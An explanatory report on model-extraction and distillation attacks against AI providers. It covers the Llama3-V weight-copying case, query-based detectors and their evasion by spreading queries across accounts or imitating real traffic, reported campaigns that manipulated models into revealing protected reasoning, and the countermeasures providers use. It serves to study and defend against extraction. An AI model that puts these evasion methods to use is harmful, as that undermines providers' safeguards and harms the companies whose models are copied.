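Java Tech Enthusiast's article *Did Stanford's Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?* gives figures for this comparison, but they need some caution because it is a republished summary, not the developers' own report. On 1,000 images of the slips, the two models gave identical answers 87 per cent of the time, far more often than any other pair tested. Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong, including 182 that both got wrong.

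These numbers also give the count of shared mistakes. At least one model was wrong on 236 + 194 − 182 = 248 images, so both were right on the other 752. They agreed on 870 images, so they gave the same wrong answer on 870 − 752 = 118, or 65 per cent of the 182 that both got wrong. Unrelated language models reach similar rates on multiple-choice tests, but those tests offer only a few wrong options. Here a model could pick from thousands of Chinese characters, so 118 shared mistakes are much stronger evidence, even if some characters are easy to confuse.

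The answers alone could not show how Llama3-V acquired the skill. MiniCPM was an open model, so the Stanford team could in principle have trained a surrogate on its answers instead of copying its weights. The files made that unlikely. According to Java Tech Enthusiast, MiniCPM's weights ran under Llama3-V's code after someone renamed the variables. Adding a little random noise to those weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. Such noise would make two sets of weights look different in a simple comparison but leave most answers unchanged.

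The Stanford team first replied that its work predated MiniCPM and that it had reused only the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that two team members, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, apologised and withdrew the model in early June. Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reports that the developers admitted their model was "very similar" to MiniCPM. In the statement quoted by Java Tech Enthusiast, the team admitted only that the architecture was similar, so the evidence that it copied the weights still comes mainly from the files and the shared mistakes.

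## Detecting extraction from the queries a provider receives

A provider can look for an extraction that is still under way by examining the queries it receives and the accounts, payments and network addresses behind them. Comparing outputs cannot reveal such an extraction, because the extractor receives genuine answers and may not have trained a surrogate yet. The reference is a sample of ordinary traffic, and the null hypothesis is that the queries come from ordinary customers.

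### Distances between a client's queries

*PRADA* (2018) describes an early detector for image classifiers. It measures the distance between each image a client sends and that client's earlier images. For an ordinary client, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. Extractors often altered existing images in controlled steps to learn as much as possible about the victim model from each answer, and the distances between those images do not follow a normal distribution.

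Suppose an ordinary client's distances cluster around 10, with few below 7 or above 13. An extractor sends 100 photographs of the same kind, then a slightly altered version of each. The altered images are all about 2 away from their originals, which adds a second peak to the distribution of distances. PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk score to measure how well each client's distances fit a bell curve. The score is close to 1 for a good fit and lower for a poor one, and PRADA flags clients with low scores.

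*D-ADD* (2025) points out that PRADA works when the extractor mixes natural images with synthetic ones that are far from them. *ES Attack* (2020) describes an extraction that used only synthetic images. PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 images tested, and the researchers also considered it too slow for commercial use.

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner introduced in 2021, looks for similar queries directly. A neural network converts each query into a vector, and the detector counts the pairs of vectors that are unusually close. An extractor who keeps altering the same images produces many such pairs. Both detectors analyze each account's queries separately, so an extractor can make them less effective by dividing queries among several accounts.

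### Comparing batches with ordinary traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, examine whole batches of text queries, which can come from one account or many. The provider takes these steps:

1. Convert every query into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. Draw 20 batches of past ordinary queries, each as large as the incoming batch, and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the incoming batch and each of them. This is the statistic that Gao and colleagues used to compare endpoints, with similarity of meaning in place of matching tokens.
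3. Average the 20 results and flag the batch if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the value that only 5 per cent of comparisons between two ordinary batches exceed, so the provider needs no examples of extraction to set it.

The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairings of extraction queries with ordinary ones, using batches of 1,500. They also adapted PRADA and SEAT to the same task. The table shows the percentage of batches each detector flagged, by the share of the batch that came from an extractor.

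| Detector | None (false alarms) | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

The MMD detector's false-alarm rate is well below the 5 per cent that its threshold seems to allow, probably because the threshold comes from single comparisons, whereas the score of an incoming batch is an average of 20, which varies less. Even at a rate of 0.3 per cent, a provider that received a billion queries a day and checked them in batches of 1,500 would get about 2,000 false alarms a day.

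The choice of ordinary traffic is a bigger weakness. In each pairing, the ordinary test batches came from the same source as the reference, such as film reviews or medical questions, so the detector was never tested on honest customers with an unusual use for the model. A company that sends 1,500 insurance claims to a general-purpose chatbot would differ sharply from average traffic without extracting anything.

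### Queries that look ordinary

MEA-Bench, a benchmark of extraction attacks developed by Liu, Dong and others, tested the same three detectors on two attacks. SeqKD took its 1,000 queries from a pool of mostly real chatbot requests. QEDKS started with three questions and generated 498 more from templates and 499 as follow-ups to the victim model's answers. The table gives the percentage of batches each detector flagged.

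| Detector | SeqKD | QEDKS | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PRADA | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| SEAT | 5 | 100 | 0 |

MMD and SEAT caught every batch of generated queries, but no detector caught more than one of the 20 SeqKD batches. The false-alarm rates are very imprecise because Liu and colleagues held back only four batches of ordinary traffic to measure them. PRADA's rate of 25 per cent reflects one flagged batch, and even a detector that flagged none of the four could have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 53 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

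Each batch contained only 50 queries, which makes detection harder than with 1,500. But larger batches might not help much against an extractor who copies real users' requests, because the extractor's queries may hardly differ from theirs.

But ordinary queries may also be less useful to the extractor. In the benchmark's defence experiments, the QEDKS surrogate averaged 63.3 per cent on the standard tests and the SeqKD surrogate averaged 57.6 per cent. The QEDKS surrogate was also trained more intensively, so the queries may not explain the whole difference. Still, an extractor who wants a particular skill has good reason to ask about it repeatedly, which makes the queries easier to recognise.

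### Campaigns against commercial models

An extractor can make repetition less obvious by spreading the queries over many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold a little over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account, less than half of one 1,500-query batch.

The companies reached Claude through relays, according to Anthropic. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction queries with other customers' requests. The online law and security publication Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

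Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, because a single prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable. If hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, that suggests someone is collecting training data.

The table summarises what Anthropic reported about each company. Request metadata is information that accompanies a query, apart from its text.

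| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence of who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

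Shared payment methods and synchronised activity also linked DeepSeek's accounts to one another. In some cases, other companies in the industry had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

None of the evidence Anthropic described came from comparing the three companies' models with Claude. In MiniMax's case such a comparison was impossible at first, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

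If accurate, these records are strong evidence of who collected Claude's answers but weaker evidence of what the companies did with them, since a company might discard the answers or use them only to evaluate its own model. Outsiders cannot check the attribution because the announcement does not include the logs. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and cited the campaigns to argue for US export controls on chips, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

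Other American companies have made similar reports. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini, and a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a White House memo described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

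In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign that had begun by the first week of July. The operators were after protected reasoning, the record a model keeps as it works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. They manipulated the model into reproducing this reasoning in its replies, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which is more cautious than saying that someone had trained a model on the results.

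Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Distillation is one of the seven kinds of misuse it describes. The only case involving Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, was a distillation case.

### The US government's advisory

The advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* dates it to 8 September 2026. The agencies say that these six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

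Unlike Anthropic's February announcement, the advisory links particular victims to particular surrogates. For example, it says that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, which may be the Fable or Mythos case in Anthropic's threat report. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot AI list the models and skills involved, but not the records or tests that connected the models.

Some details in those lists are inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and its sources included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for models later than the original R1. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download.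 These problems are a reason not to rely on the individual links without further evidence, though they do not disprove the main accusation.

How much the companies gained is also uncertain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written after Anthropic's February announcement, called the issue complex. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, fewer than the 200,000 answers Pan and colleagues used to train a single small surrogate, so it seems unlikely that distillation from Claude alone was central to DeepSeek's progress. However, the agencies' claim covers more victims and a longer period, and a small set of well-chosen answers can be more useful than its size suggests.

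The advisory recommends that providers look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. It also urges providers, cloud companies and relays to compare records, because an extractor who splits a campaign across several services may not stand out on any of them.

### Restricting access to reasoning

Many of providers' countermeasures protect reasoning, which can teach a surrogate more than the final answer does. 许超 (Xu Chao), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports on Anthropic's tests with Claude Opus 4.8. A surrogate trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with 71.8 per cent when trained on summaries of the reasoning. Summaries are therefore less useful to a surrogate, but measuring how much it still learns from them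 requires its score before training.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new measures have reduced the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. 许超 describes three main kinds:

- **Limits on access.** API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. This makes it harder to try repeatedly to draw out the same reasoning. Older Claude models also cannot read newer models' reasoning.
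- **Detection.** A two-stage classifier recognises and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent.
- **Higher costs.** Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests where the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began extracting.

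Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens is now "10 to 100 times lower", a reduction of 90 to 99 per cent. This figure leaves out Claude's ordinary answers, which customers still receive and an extractor can train on. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so the figures from before and after the change would both omit any campaign it never noticed.

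A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would block 1,000 of every million honest requests. If extraction attempts are rare, most of the blocked requests could come from honest customers. A blocked request does much less harm than a public accusation of copying, but the customer may now have to pay for the blocked request. Anthropic acknowledges this cost, and says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers.

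OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests cover only the attacks OpenAI tried, and extractors will look for others.

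OpenAI also found that surrogates trained on exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that some defences look effective right after distillation but fail once the extractor adds reinforcement learning. These findings could both be right if the advantage of exact reasoning shrinks with more reinforcement learning.

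O'Shei objects that hiding reasoning also harms legitimate customers, who pay for the reasoning tokens and may need to read them to notice that an automated process is going wrong before it does damage.

### Altering answers to suspected extractors

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory also recommends that providers subtly change their answers to suspected extractors to make the answers less useful for training. MEA-Bench tested three ways to do this. ADS changes how the victim model selects words, DOGe retrains the part of the model that scores possible next tokens, and Trace Rewriting rewords each finished answer. The table shows each method's effect on the surrogate's accuracy and then its fidelity, in percentage points, compared with training on unaltered answers.

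| Attack | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | −0.8; −0.025 | −1.1; −0.023 | −0.3; −0.005 |
| QEDKS | −3.5; −0.216 | +0.4; +0.038 | −0.8; −0.052 |
| SODA | +0.6; −0.002 | −0.2; 0 | −0.6; −0.006 |

Only ADS had a substantial effect, and only on QEDKS. DOGe slightly improved the QEDKS surrogate. Most of the other differences are too small to mean much, given that two runs of SeqKD elsewhere in the benchmark differed by almost three percentage points. SeqKD and SODA also gained little from the unaltered answers, so a defence could not have reduced their gains by much. The agencies add that extractors already try to detect such countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect.

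Someone who collects reference outputs by sending an official endpoint thousands of short, repetitive prompts may look like an extractor to the provider. If the provider responds by altering its answers, the reference outputs no longer represent what other customers receive, and a relay that passes on the genuine model's answers could fail the comparison.
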